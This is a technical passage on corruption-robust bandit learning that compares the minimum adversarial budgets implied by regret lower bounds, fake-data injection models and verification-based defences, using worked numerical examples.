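A lower bound on regret gives an upper bound on the budget an attacker needs. If an adversary with budget C can force regret of at least bC on every algorithm, then a budget of L/b is enough to cause regret L, at least in the problem that the proof constructs. The table compares the minimum budgets with the budgets of such attacks, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The example uses L = 100,000, a million rounds and ten experts, arms or features.

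| Setting and adversary | Minimum cost | Example | Source of the minimum | Attack with a cost of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, weak | L − R | 100,000 | Amir and colleagues | Hide the best expert |
| Separate arms, weak | L − R | 98,800 | Zimmert and Seldin | Hide the best arm in every round |
| Separate arms, strong | (L − R)/K | 9,900 | Wang and colleagues | Hide the best arm only when the learner pulls it |
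| Linear rewards, weak | (L − R)/√d | 28,500 | Liu and colleagues | Erase the faint signals from other arms that point to the best one |
| Linear rewards, strong | (L − R)/d | 9,000 | He and colleagues | Hide the one good arm among d |

For example, a strong adversary that hides the best of ten separate arms for the whole game uses 10,000 units of corruption and causes a regret of 90,000. The formula gives a minimum of about 8,900 units for that regret. Di and Gu obtained the minimum in the last row, up to logarithmic factors, for linear rewards with adversarial weights.

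All these figures are for clean regret. When the learner incurs the corrupted losses, Ito's square-root bound for experts implies that the minimum corruption an attacker needs grows with the square of L. Causing a regret of 1,000 then requires about 41,000 units of corruption, ignoring constants, compared with about 1,000 units for clean regret.

A large value of a can reflect a real weakness and not just a loose proof. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* includes a lower bound of order κC, where κ is large if click probabilities can be close to zero. In its construction, the adversary has to alter a reward only when the true reward is 1, which happens in a fraction p of the rounds, while the learner loses 1/2 − p in every round. If p is 1%, one unit of budget lasts for about 100 rounds and causes about 49 units of regret. (The proof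 guarantees an average of only 1.8 per unit.)

### When the learner sets the minimum itself

The table's minimum costs for strong adversaries assume a learner that takes C, the attacker's assumed budget, as an input. Setting C effectively sets how much an attack must cost. For example, the algorithm of He and colleagues guarantees nothing against an attacker who spends more than the assumed budget. Each of these minimum costs is the largest C that keeps the learner's bound below L.

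Regret can rise suddenly when corruption exceeds the amount the learner allows for. In the two-arm game, a learner whose confidence intervals allow for 1,000 units of corruption keeps its regret to about 5,460 if the adversary uses no more than that. An adversary that set the better arm's rewards to zero from the start would make the learner drop that arm after about 3,300 units of corruption, raising its regret to about 99,400.

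*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) measured the effect of corruption within the assumed budget. The learner also has limited resources, which its actions use up. Over 20,000 rounds, the simulated adversary corrupted up to 1,000 rounds in which one particular action was best. It used 0.4 units of corruption per round to make that action appear less rewarding and more resource-intensive. With the full 400 units, relative regret rose from 0.76% to 1.33% for the robust learner and to 2.01% for a non-robust one. At these rates, an attacker would need about 2.2 times as much corruption to do the same harm to the robust learner. The simulation spread the corruption over the eligible rounds, so the ratio could be quite different for an attack designed to exploit each learner's weaknesses.

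### Attackers who want something other than regret

An attacker may want an outcome that adds little to regret. Suppose an advertiser's ad is worse than the best one by a gap of 0.001. Showing it in all one million rounds adds 1,000 to the platform's regret, which is less than the logarithmic rate of 1,243, so the formula gives no minimum amount of corruption. For Tsallis-INF, this is true of any ad with a gap below about 0.0077.

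Regret bounds also don't limit the harm to any particular user. In a medical trial, one wrong treatment adds at most 1 to the regret, however serious it is for the patient.

A bound on average regret also sets no minimum on what an attacker must spend to ruin one game in a hundred, because that adds only 1,000 to the average. A high-probability bound rules out such an attack if the bound's failure probability is below 1%.

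### What a unit of corruption costs in practice

The budget C measures changes to rewards, not money or accounts. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that real attackers can rarely overwrite genuine feedback. Someone promoting a restaurant, for example, can't rewrite diners' reviews but can post new ones from fake accounts. In their model, the attacker inserts fake records, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the permitted range. Zeng and colleagues measure both the number of fake records and the total distance between the fake rewards and the arms' true means. A fake reward of 0 for an arm with mean 0.6 adds one to the number of records and 0.6 to the total distance.

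Both costs can provably grow more slowly than T while UCB, Thompson sampling or ε-greedy chooses the target arm in nearly all genuine rounds. For UCB, the number of fake records per arm can be of order log T. None of these learners was designed to resist corruption, so the theorems do not show how much corruption an attack on a robust learner would require.

Fake records could get around BARBAR's defence. Suppose BARBAR plans 100 pulls of an arm in an epoch of 10,000 rounds. One unit of a weak adversary's corruption shifts the arm's estimated mean by about 1/10,000 on average. If the platform accepts a fake record for an arm it did not choose, that record can shift the estimate by about 1/100.

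A bot that visits a website sees the ad before deciding whether to click, as a strong adversary would, but it can't alter the clicks of real visitors. It also uses up a visit when the platform shows an ad the attacker doesn't care about. If the platform shows ten ads equally often, the bot needs about ten visits for each chance to corrupt the reward of a particular ad.

Even if the minimum corruption needed for an attack grows in proportion to T, an attacker may be able to produce it easily. The BADBOX 2.0 botnet could send 46,150 fake ad requests in less than six seconds. The minimum helps a platform only if its filters make each successful fake request expensive.

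### Paying for true rewards

The platform can also pay to check some of its data. Rangi and colleagues let the learner verify a pull by seeing its true reward, for example through an audit or a secure channel. Their simplest method verifies every pull while it searches for the best arm, then plays that arm for the rest of the game. It ignores all further feedback, so no amount of corruption can change its choice.

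This keeps regret at the clean rate of order log T/Δ per inferior arm and takes order log T/Δ² verifications for each. Over a million rounds, a learner using the confidence intervals of active arm elimination would verify about 11,050 pulls of each of the ten arms, or 110,500 in total, which is 11% of the rounds. Over a billion rounds, it would verify about 166,000 pulls, or less than 0.02%. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no learner can keep its regret at order log T against every attack with fewer than order log T verifications.

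If the learner can make only B verifications and the attacker's budget is unlimited, regret on the hardest problems is at least of order T√(K/B). For T = 1,000,000, K = 10 and B = 10,000, this is about 31,600 before constants. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and verifications is at least of order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000, whatever B is.

When the attacker's budget is also limited, a modified version of BARBAR uses the verified rewards to limit how far false ones can move its estimates. Against a weak adversary, the corruption term in its regret is of order

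$$K\min\Big\{C,\ \frac{T}{\sqrt{B/K}}\Big\},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Past a certain point, spending more therefore does not increase the damage that the attacker can guarantee itself under this bound. In the running example, however, that limit falls below the maximum regret of 100,000 only when B exceeds 100,000, which is almost enough to find the best arm by the simpler method. Rangi and colleagues can extend the combined approach to strong adversaries if the learner knows C, but they left the case of unknown C open.
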